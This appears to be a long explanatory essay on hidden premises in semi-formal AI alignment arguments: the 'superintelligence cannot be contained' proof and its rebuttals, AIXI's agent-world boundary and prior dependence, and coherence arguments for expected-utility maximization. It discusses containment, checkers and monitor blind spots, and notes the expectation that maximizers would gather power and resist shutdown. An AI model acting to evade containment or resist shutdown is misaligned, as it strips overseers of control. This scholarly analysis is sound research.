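# Semi-formal reasoning in AI alignment arguments, and the assumptions that notation can hide

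## What semi-formal arguments are, and where an unstated premise can sit

A semi-formal argument uses symbols, equations or theorems for some of its steps and ordinary language for the rest. Such arguments are common in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and in the wider debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of that debate developed on mailing lists, forums and blogs, where a writer can post an equation, draw a conclusion from it in prose and get replies the same day. Journal papers on AI risk also often mix notation and prose.

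In a mathematical proof, every step must follow from stated definitions and premises. A proof checker such as Lean can verify the steps, but not whether the definitions match the things people care about. A simulation runs a model under chosen settings, and anyone who doubts a setting can change it and run the simulation again. Philosophers often write an argument as a numbered list of premises followed by a conclusion. Even if the list contains no symbols, a reader who rejects the conclusion can go through the premises to find the one they disagree with. This is harder with a semi-formal argument, which uses symbols for some steps and prose for others, because the link between the two is not listed as a premise.

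*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives a short argument, headed "Proof", that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Suppose a person could. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Proof by contradiction is a sound form, but the conclusion depends on the premise that whoever can predict a decision is as smart as whoever made it. This premise is unstated, since it appears openly in neither the text nor the notation. It is also open to a counterexample, because a clerk with a copy of the program and unlimited time could predict its output by working through the code line by line, without being as smart as the system.

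### Five places to look

1. What a variable ranges over. "The agent picks the best available action" may describe a harmless agent if the list of actions leaves out copying itself to another computer, and a dangerous one if the list includes it.
2. The measure behind "most", that is, the rule for how much weight each possibility gets. Among squares with sides of up to two metres, half have sides under one metre if every length counts equally, and only a quarter do if every area counts equally.
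3. Independence. Two events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Two monitors that each miss one attack in a hundred will both miss one in ten thousand if their misses are independent, and one in a hundred if they have the same blind spot.
4. The order of "for every" and "there is". For every lock in a building there is a key that opens it, but there is a key that opens every lock only if somebody has cut a master key.
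5. A technical term that borrows an everyday word. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, so a system that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas counts as safe.

In that last example, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* states its definition openly, so the premise is hidden only when somebody repeats the title without the definition. The paper shows that a system that is safe in this sense, and that people assume to be safe, cannot match humans at everything, because it cannot solve some problems whose solutions a human can find easily and prove correct. It also warns that real deployments may rely on other, practical meanings of safety and trust.

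### The halting problem and the contained superintelligence

One argument about AI risk shows several of these gaps. It starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program answers it correctly in every case. The halting problem is undecidable because, for any proposed checker, somebody can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

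Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended the result to harm. They write R for a program and D for its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Harm(R, D) is a checker that always stops, returning TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. For any program T and any input I, one can build a new program that runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that does harm and finishes in a finite time. T is a pure calculation with no contact with the outside world, so the new program does harm exactly when T stops. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether T stops. Because this works for any T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

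The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker for all programs, while the paper's title concerns one kind of machine. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with a numbered assumption that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that its input includes everything such a universal machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no program can compute a solution to the containment problem.

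The first issue is the order of the quantifiers. Turing's method shows that for every checker there is a program on which the checker fails. This is easily misread as "there is a program on which every checker fails", which is false for a single program with a single input. Either the run does harm or it does not, so one of two trivial checkers, the one that always returns TRUE or the one that always returns FALSE, gets it right. Finding out which one takes a proof about that particular program, and the theorem does not rule out such proofs.

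Some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless from a given set of axioms. One example, though someone would have to build it on purpose, is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and does harm if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from them.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made the main objection the month after the paper came out. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the case to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers reason every day about what specific programs will do, and specialists in formal verification, the mathematical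 checking of software, have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They grant that verification works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they hold that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot belong to such a class. They use their assumption about universal simulation to close the gap, and it has some force. If we fix one universal machine and vary only its input, the question of which inputs lead to harm can still be undecidable.

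For this to work, the machine has to execute any program in its input, including the harmful operation. Being able to simulate any program is a weaker property. An ordinary laptop can do that, within the limits of its memory, and can run a suspicious program in a sealed environment where the program's commands affect nothing outside. The proof relies on this distinction when it treats T as harmless because T has no contact with the world. CSER treats this as an engineering choice, since designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The reply also uses one of the paper's own quotations as a counterargument. Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, yet hardly anyone concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

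The word "containable" carries a further premise. In the paper's definition, a control strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and must allow it to act otherwise. Containment in the everyday sense requires only the first. A prison that holds some innocent people is unjust, but it still contains the guilty. The theorem does not rule out containment by a checker with three possible answers (harmful, safe, cannot tell), provided that the operators block everything in the third group. Such a checker will block many harmless actions, perhaps so many that the machine is useless, but that is an engineering question on which the halting problem has no bearing. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible and describe the best case as an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but all of those errors could be false alarms.

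Their example of a difficult problem now illustrates the gap. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a bare-bones model of a computer) that, among all machines with n internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No program can recognise busy beavers for every n, but the five-state case has been settled. In 2021 it was still open, with about 40 machines that nobody could prove to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved in the proof checker Coq that no five-state machine beats the champion found in 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps.

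Alfonseca and colleagues also make a smaller mistake about Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. They state it for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, meaning one that some machines have and others lack. But the theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not properties of its code. Having fewer than a hundred states is a non-trivial property of a machine, and anyone can check it by counting. Undecidability also has to be shown separately for each trait. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues, against the 2021 paper, that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being contained.

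### What became of the argument

Some people accept the objection but think it changes little. Yampolskiy, writing before the journal version appeared, had already noted that the containment proof holds only for arbitrary programs. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that researchers fortunately don't have to control a machine that might as well have come from outer space, because they can design the machine for safety. Yampolskiy agrees in theory, but expects that in practice the first general AI will be an arbitrary program anyway. He bases an estimate on conference attendance. A large machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, or 1%. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, their share rises to about 9%, which leaves a chance of about 91% that people without safety in mind will build the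 first such system.

The arithmetic is correct, but attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build what. The larger problem is that the estimate uses "arbitrary" to mean a program whose developers did not put safety first, while in Rice's theorem the word means that a checker must handle every possible program, including those written to defeat it. A careless program can be very hard to analyse, and that would be a good reason to worry, but the halting problem would not be the cause of the difficulty.

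Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* omits the restriction to a universal checker. It restates the 2021 proof alongside Gödel's theorem and other results, and presents them as collectively proving that containment is impossible. It also argues that explicit control is structurally flawed because no machine can consistently follow the order "Disobey this order". But that order's paradox does not extend to ordinary orders such as "keep the valve shut". Haider's practical advice, to put resources into detecting and limiting harmful behaviour, is sensible and does not depend on the proofs.

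In 2006 Shane Legg, then a doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, sketched a proof that no AI could be proven "friendly", the term then used for an AI that would reliably not harm people. The proof was flawed, and he abandoned it. According to one later reader's reconstruction, Legg argued that proving a system both powerful and safe requires first proving that it is powerful, which Gödel-style limits on proof prevent. The same reader noticed a gap in this argument, since someone could assume the system is powerful and prove the conditional statement "if this system is powerful, then it is safe".

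Yampolskiy quotes a passage, apparently by Legg, that leaves open whether friendliness can be proved. Its author concedes that "trying to prove that you can't prove friendliness is also hard", but he still suspected that proofs of friendliness were impossible. He asked for a completely formal definition of "friendly", without which he could not see the field getting very far. Legg did prove, in a related theorem, that very powerful predictors of computable sequences are necessarily complex and that beyond a certain point mathematical analysis cannot discover them. For that theorem he had an exact definition of the thing he was proving limits about, but he had no such definition of "friendly". When his proof about friendliness failed, he reasonably withdrew the argument but kept the suspicion.

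In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. They accept that no verifier can decide for every AI whether all its outputs will pass, so they restrict the class of systems. Engineers can start with a finite set of components and operations that they have proved to have this property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

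The worked example is a feed-forward neural network, which does a fixed amount of calculation on each input and therefore always stops. If inputs are L bits long, a verifier could in principle run the network on all 2^L of them and have the judge check each output. The question is therefore decidable, but for L = 100 this would take about 10^30 runs, which is infeasible in practice. A method that needs less computation is to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. This works for any model that is sure to stop, though it adds computing time and loses some accuracy.

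The filter guarantees that no output the judge rejects will leave the system. It does not guarantee that the judge rejects the right outputs, and Melo and colleagues name defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. Any harm from an output such as a line of code or a piece of advice happens later and through other people. So "aligned" here is another everyday word with a technical meaning. The reply still refutes the claim that undecidability rules out guarantees, and it moves the hard part of the problem from checking a system to defining the check.

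### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer used "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols without tying them tightly together, which leaves an author room to slide between what the mathematics establishes and what the prose asserts. Romer thought this style let academic politics pass for science. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied the term to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), using it for mathematics that impresses or obscures when it should clarify.

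One of their examples is Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did not cover Adam's main use, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam still worked well. The faulty theorem did little harm because anyone could run the algorithm and check whether it worked, but nobody can check a claim about a superintelligence that way before one is built.

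Psychologists have tested experimentally whether equations alone make readers more trusting. But mathiness in Romer's sense requires more than equations, and the 2021 containment paper is a mixed case. Its theorem is correct and its bridging assumption is numbered, but the title and the word "contained" slip between formal and everyday meanings.

### The dispute over formalization

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, has made the general case for precision. Another researcher had asked why AI risk should need theorems when people can make a sandwich from ingredients in a new arrangement without one, even though that also means extrapolating from experience. Kosoy answered that sandwich-making resembles tasks people have always done, depends on human taste, and allows many attempts, whereas advanced AI is unfamiliar, raises questions about agents in general,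 and may not let people recover from errors. Under those conditions, Kosoy argued, people need theory to know what they can safely infer from an experiment.

On this account, precise statements let other people check them and build on them without sharing the author's intuitions. They also let the author inspect them, which matters because people often believe things for reasons they are unaware of. Kosoy considers numerical exactness less important, since models of AI risk will probably contain quantities that anyone can estimate only to the nearest power of ten. The containment dispute supports some of this. Alfonseca and colleagues had written down their assumption about universal simulation, so the Cambridge reply could address it directly.

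Some people want proofs about AI for reasons other than certainty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a narrower reason, which concerns an AI that rewrites its own code many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1% risk of disaster, a hundred rewrites have a total risk of about 63%. Statistical tests that leave a 1% risk each time are therefore not good enough, whereas a proof might carry over from one version to the next.

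Sceptics answer that a proof is only as good as the match between its premises and the machine. One of them imagines a team with a fully machine-checked proof that its training process will yield an obedient AI. The equations describe training as a smooth flow, but real training moves in small jumps, and at one fork a jump lands on the wrong side. Defenders reply that such a team chose its premises badly and should have tested them along the way. They add that a theorem of the form "if X holds, this system is safe" is useful whenever people have better grounds for X than they had for the system's safety.

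A different complaint is that some arguments are too informal. One critic has said that readers on AI risk forums have endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, for instance that AIs will be "rational agents", and that machine-learning researchers who notice this stop listening. The critic thought that many of these arguments contain important intuitions and that proper definitions or well-described experiments could rescue them. Others objected that plenty of clear writing contains neither, and that a community may sketch ideas before it formalizes them, so long as everyone knows that they are sketches. That condition is hard to meet because a sketch with an equation in it looks much like a result, especially to someone who follows a link to it a year later.

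In 2026 a newcomer to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, compared parts of the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, the French psychoanalyst who wrote his theories in algebraic symbols. The newcomer argued that researchers stack abstractions on metaphors without examining how they connect to reality. One example was the idea of a boundary. A series of essays introduced it through an employee who keeps work and private life apart, and later defined it as an approximate "Markov blanket", a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. The critic liked the idea but doubted that it was ready for such an exact definition.

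One commenter noted a tension in the essay, which accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. The two charges are compatible, since a precise definition can rest on a vague idea, but they call for different remedies. The critic proposed stating the assumptions as axioms. Another reply was that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, so theory is the only way to look ahead. A more sympathetic commenter recalled ending a talk on the field in Tokyo by asking whether any of it mattered. The theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 there have been language models that can at least simulate one, but hardly anyone had looked inside such a model to see whether it reasons as any of the theories describe.

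## AIXI: an optimality theorem that keeps the agent outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build it, because no computer can work out its choices exactly. Hutter meant it to define precisely what the best possible learner would do with unlimited computing power. It soon came up in arguments about AI risk, partly because most other designs for general AI at the time were too vague for anyone to show that they would fail.

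### How AIXI chooses an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and its environment as two computers that exchange messages in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible, but it does not know which program the environment runs.

1. It considers every program that the environment might be running and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.
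2. It discards every program that would have sent different observations or rewards from those it has received so far.
3. For each policy, meaning a rule that says what to do in each situation, it works out the total future reward under each remaining program, multiplies it by the program's weight and adds up the results.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum, waits for the reply and starts again.

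In symbols, AIXI picks the policy p that maximizes Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · V(p, q), where the sum runs over the remaining programs q and V(p, q) is the future reward p would collect from q. Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter has eight times the weight. The shorter program gives 1 point for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program gives 0 points for the left button and 10 for the right. If we count the longer program's weight as 1, the weighted sums are 8 for left and 10 for right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though it assigns the shorter program a much higher probability.

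The first two steps come from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. If the data come from a computable source, its predictions converge on the correct probabilities. Hutter hoped for a similar result for agents that act, but he labelled the statement that AIXI is universally optimal a claim, not a theorem. He remarked that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". One of his examples shows the difficulty. An agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none forever, and two possible worlds differ only in which action does which, so no agent can do well in both.

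He was less guarded about his assumptions in April 2002, when he offered the theory for discussion on a mailing list and wrote that he assumed only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. In a reply headed *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) restated the model as two communicating computers. Dai objected that the environment hands out the rewards, so unless it is as clever as the agent, the agent will find ways to collect them without achieving anything, much as drug users do.

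Hutter's definition also gives the two computers "mutually inaccessible work tapes", so neither can read or alter the other's memory. This separation is a further assumption, but he doesn't include it in his stated assumptions. A reader who knows only those would expect the theory to cover an agent that is part of a computable world.

### AIXI-tl and its theorem

AIXI-tl is Hutter's version of AIXI for a finite computer. Its user limits programs to l bits and to t steps of computing time per cycle, and also limits the length of proofs. Each program is a candidate policy that must output a reward estimate along with its action. AIXI-tl first searches all proofs up to the length limit and keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the estimate never exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's weighting. In every cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest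 estimate.

According to the theorem, AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits that has such a proof. The phrase is technical and means that the reward estimate for AIXI-tl's action is always at least as high as the other program's. Hutter points out that the guarantee does not cover a program that acts well but cannot quickly show how well it is doing. AIXI-tl needs a computing time of about 2^l · t per cycle, after an even longer search for proofs.

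People dropped these conditions when they passed the result on. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of mailing-list excerpts on Hutter's website, one contributor summarizes the result as showing that AIXI-tl is provably as intelligent as any other program of its length, up to constant factors that may be very large, but leaves out the requirement of a proof. Another contributor admired the work but complained that it made "implicit assumptions" without qualification, and did not name them.

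### The 2003 mailing-list debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named one the following year on the same list. He was arguing with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel expected programmers to learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one, and was unsure whether they would ever need a systematic theory. Yudkowsky thought an AI could seem to learn good behaviour until it was clever enough to be dangerous, and proposed AIXI as a practice case. AIXI's definition was complete, so nobody could defend it by appealing to features to be added later.

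Yudkowsky said there was a fair, physically realizable test that humans could pass and AIXI-tl could not, with success measured purely by reward. Shane Legg guessed that the test would give AIXI-tl a series of mathematical claims, including Gödel statements that are true but unprovable in a given system, and reward correct answers. Yudkowsky replied that humans would have no advantage on such a test, since they know only that a Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. AIXI-tl would use the rewards to infer whatever rule the examiner used to mark the answers, and would probably beat humans at applying it.

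He had in mind a game against a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Two copies of AIXI-tl play one round, and each treats the other's move as part of its environment. Hutter models simultaneous moves by fixing the environment's reply before it receives the agent's action, so the probability c that the other player cooperates is the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating earns 3c on average, while defecting earns 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c, which is always more. If AIXI-tl follows AIXI's calculation, both copies defect and get 1 point each. Two copies of a person who reasons "whatever I choose, my copy will choose too" cooperate and get 3 each.

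This result is compatible with Hutter's mathematics. Hutter uses V(p, q) to compare policies p in the same environment q, and no policy can get more than 1 point against an opponent that defects. The humans do better because each of them faces another human. When the environment contains a copy of the agent, changing p also changes q, so the optimality claim needs the premise that the environment does not contain, copy or read the agent. Hutter's stated assumption that the environment is computable does not guarantee this, since a world with two copies of AIXI-tl is computable.

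The test is harder to defend if the copies play many rounds and the model lets the environment's reply depend on the agent's current action. "The other player does what I do" is a short program. Once both copies have happened to cooperate, that program fits the whole record and makes cooperation the better choice. AIXI-tl's handicap is in the first round, when it would have to reason from the fact that somebody has copied it.

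Many game theorists would also say that defecting is rational even against a copy, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Yudkowsky rejected this. In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, a message to another list that May, Yudkowsky (2003) recommended choosing as if one's decision controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents one's decision system, wherever copies of it run. On the AGI list he called this the "Golden Law", but he had explained the underlying theory to only two people, so he offered the game as an example that others could check without the theory. Goertzel answered that he had not thought hard about AIXI and that his team understood its own system far better. The example exposed a gap in the optimality claim but did not change Goertzel's plans.

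Years later, forum users still disagreed about whether the test was fair. One objected to grading minds on a "cherry-picked selection of games", and another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* proposes a test without copies. The player sees a random-looking string, presses one of two buttons, and then sees a second string from which a standard scrambling function produces the first. Button 1 always pays a dollar, so a person would ignore the strings and press it. AIXI-tl has difficulty because its computing time is limited and nobody knows a practical way to run the scrambling backwards. The agent-environment boundary is therefore not its only weakness.

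### What AIXI can learn about itself

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), described games that AIXI-tl loses once it is built into a physical machine. In one, a player wins by changing its own program. AIXI-tl cannot do that through an ordinary output channel. It can if its designers connect the channel to its program memory, but after the first change it may no longer be AIXI-tl, and then Hutter's theorem no longer applies to it.

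One commenter objected that any agent without detailed knowledge of its machine would probably wreck itself in this way, so the problem was ignorance and not the boundary. Another suggested running AIXI-tl in a protected layer, where it would write programs for the rest of the robot and restore a backup after each one. Soares accepted that such variants might work but thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification.

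The longest exchange was about what Solomonoff induction can learn. One commenter imagined an AIXI robot in a room with a mirror. The programs that AIXI considers include detailed simulations of the room with the robot in it, and those that match the camera's record gain weight, so AIXI could apparently learn that it had a body. Soares replied that AIXI could learn about a machine that behaves just like it, but would still not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the machine's code, because it calculates on the assumption that it will keep choosing as AIXI does.

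The commenter then traced the signals through such a simulation and found that it covers the physics from the robot's motors to its camera, but that each new action comes from outside it. Whatever happens to the simulated processor, the next action is still the one that maximizes the sum. The same commenter later reread Hutter's equations and became unsure whether everyone had been interpreting them correctly. In a related thread, a defender of Soares's view conceded that AIXI does consider worlds that stop responding to its signals and start responding to a damaged copy's. Such a world looks the same to the agent as damage to itself, although the defender thought it generous to call this self-recognition.

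A similar dispute followed *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay that treats the barrier between agent and world as a tacit assumption about which hypotheses AIXI can consider. In a comment, one reader imagined an agent that controls several machines. The agent would notice that a destroyed machine sends no more data, and could extrapolate to the loss of its last machine. This is a good answer about death, since AIXI can predict that it will get no reward from now on. It works less well for an agent with a single body. Hutter had noted that a robot may run perfectly until its battery is flat, and so needs some built-in ability to survive.

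By the end of Soares's thread, the two sides found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Soares said that he did not object to how Solomonoff induction learns from evidence, and that his doubts were about the prior, the weights assigned before any evidence comes in. One objector said it was well known that the optimality proof required ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake. Both sides agreed that AIXI-tl would not be an ideal agent in every physical situation. Much of the earlier dispute had come from each side attributing stronger claims to the other than it had made.

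### What "up to a constant" left out

The prior also has a problem, because it depends on program length, which varies with the universal computer that runs the programs. Hutter calls this computer the reference machine. He wrote in 2003 that AIXI "(slightly) depends" on the choice of machine, because program length is defined "only up to an additive constant". The constant is the length of a program that translates one machine's language into another's. If this translator takes 100 bits, any program for the first machine will run on the second with at most 100 extra bits.

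A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but AIXI puts length in an exponent, so 100 extra bits divide a program's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. A pure predictor can recover from this because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. Each time the true program predicts a bit with certainty and a rival gives that bit a probability of one half, the true program gains a factor of two over the rival, so about 100 such observations offset the extra length. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes some action look disastrous, it may never try that action and find out that it isn't.

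Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this into a theorem. For any computable policy, however foolish, they build a "dogmatic" prior that gives a very high probability to zero reward forever after any departure from the policy. Suppose this probability is 99.9%, the best possible future is worth 1, and the agent expects 0.1 from following the policy. Departing is worth at most 0.001, so the agent keeps following the policy and never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. The prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal in the technical sense.

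Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior for an agent that cares only about its first m actions. The prior uses a new machine on which every program begins with m bits that determine which of the agent's actions to flip. For a single action, half the weight goes to programs that swap 0 and 1 and half to otherwise identical programs that do not, so both actions have the same expected reward. All policies are therefore optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits.

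The choice of reference machine also affects the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. With a different reference machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hibbard had already shown in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the measure is biased without a restriction on the choice of machine.

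Pareto optimality remained. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, where he called it a necessary condition for an optimal agent. The proof was correct, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even an agent that always presses the left button qualifies. Any policy that behaves differently must press the right button in some situation, and some environment gives full reward forever for pressing left in that situation and nothing for pressing right. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well everywhere. Because the theorem holds for every agent,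 it is no evidence that AIXI is a good one.

These results remove AIXI's guarantee of optimality, but they don't show that it would behave badly with an ordinary programming language as its reference machine. The bad cases require an unlucky or malicious choice of machine, and extra exploration can reduce the problem, though exploring is risky in a world with irreversible mistakes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) called AIXI a "sound and complete mathematical model" of a superintelligent agent. Three years later, Hutter and Leike concluded that it is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of machine. Arguments about which goals training will produce in an AI sometimes also weigh possibilities by simplicity, and anyone making such an argument needs to specify the language in which simplicity is measured.

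### Putting the agent back into the world

An agent that reasons about copies of itself can face the same kind of contradiction as in the halting problem, since each copy could predict the other and do the opposite. In 2015 researchers at MIRI proposed avoiding this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. It may answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such oracles to build agents whose prior gives some weight to the true environment even when that environment contains other agents of the same kind. A computer cannot run the oracle exactly, but it can approximate it with a program that keeps improving its answers and can be stopped at any time for a preliminary one. *Limit-Computable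 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to oracles with any finite set of possible outputs.

Hutter himself now writes about the missing premise. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who knows that nothing in the game can rewrite the player. The obvious repair is to use one universal prior to predict both the agent's actions and its observations. People had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

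Wyeth and Hutter found that, for some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never reliably learns even the simplest environment they could think of, in which each reward repeats the agent's last action. A small correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1 lets it eventually learn any deterministic environment. The failure occurs only if an adversary picks the actions, and the agent's own choices may never produce such a sequence, so it is still unknown whether the agent would behave well in practice. They prefer the version with reflective oracles, but note that it has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat the chance to improve its own program.

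The most ambitious attempt so far, with Hutter again a co-author, is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025). It replaces hypotheses about an environment with hypotheses about a whole universe that includes the agent. Its agents also predict their own actions, and treat what they do as evidence about what similar agents will do. The simplicity prior encourages this because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Such an agent can therefore cooperate with an identical copy in the prisoner's dilemma, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2003.

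To get this result, Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Anyone who thinks only an action's effects should count will still call cooperation a mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge on an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs. The proof requires the prior to give some weight to the true universe, and they use reflective oracles to ensure that it does. The prior still depends on the choice of reference machine, so an agent with unlucky beliefs could be in such an equilibrium and do badly.

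*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) removes the free choice of reference machine. It treats the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as a process, and uses that computer as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour. The agent would not initially know which machine it was running on, so it could not simply adopt the right prior.

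## Coherence theorems: what they say about agents that avoid losses

AIXI maximizes expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. The coherence argument tries to show that any sufficiently advanced AI will behave like a maximizer, whatever its design. The quantity in question is expected utility, the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up, much as AIXI does with rewards. The argument goes as follows:

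1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, some series of choices can lead it into avoidable losses.
2. Advanced AI will avoid such losses.
3. So advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

The losses are judged by the agent's own standards. Philosophers call a strategy dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls the argument "surprisingly simple" for one that predicts the behaviour of systems nobody has built. The argument matters because many people expect maximizers to gather power and resist shutdown.

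### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro assembled the argument in 2007. Economists already had a theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built from axioms in the 1940s. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, said it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that breaking them leads to losses.

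Omohundro therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it. A driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. He argued that evolution removes such flaws only in situations that actually come up, but a self-improving AI would look for them in advance. He stated as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper that accompanied the talk, concludes that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design that von Neumann's economics describes.

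Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, a hospital administrator cares only about saving the most lives. An administrator who pays $1,000,000 for a liver that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, could have saved more people with the same money. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if a life had a consistent price, even if the idea is repugnant. Yudkowsky notes that a few large or indivisible expenses can make this price imprecise.

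A harder example involves chance. In experiments, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of $5 million is less than 1/0.9 (about 1.11), and the second implies that it is more than 0.50/0.45, which is the same number.

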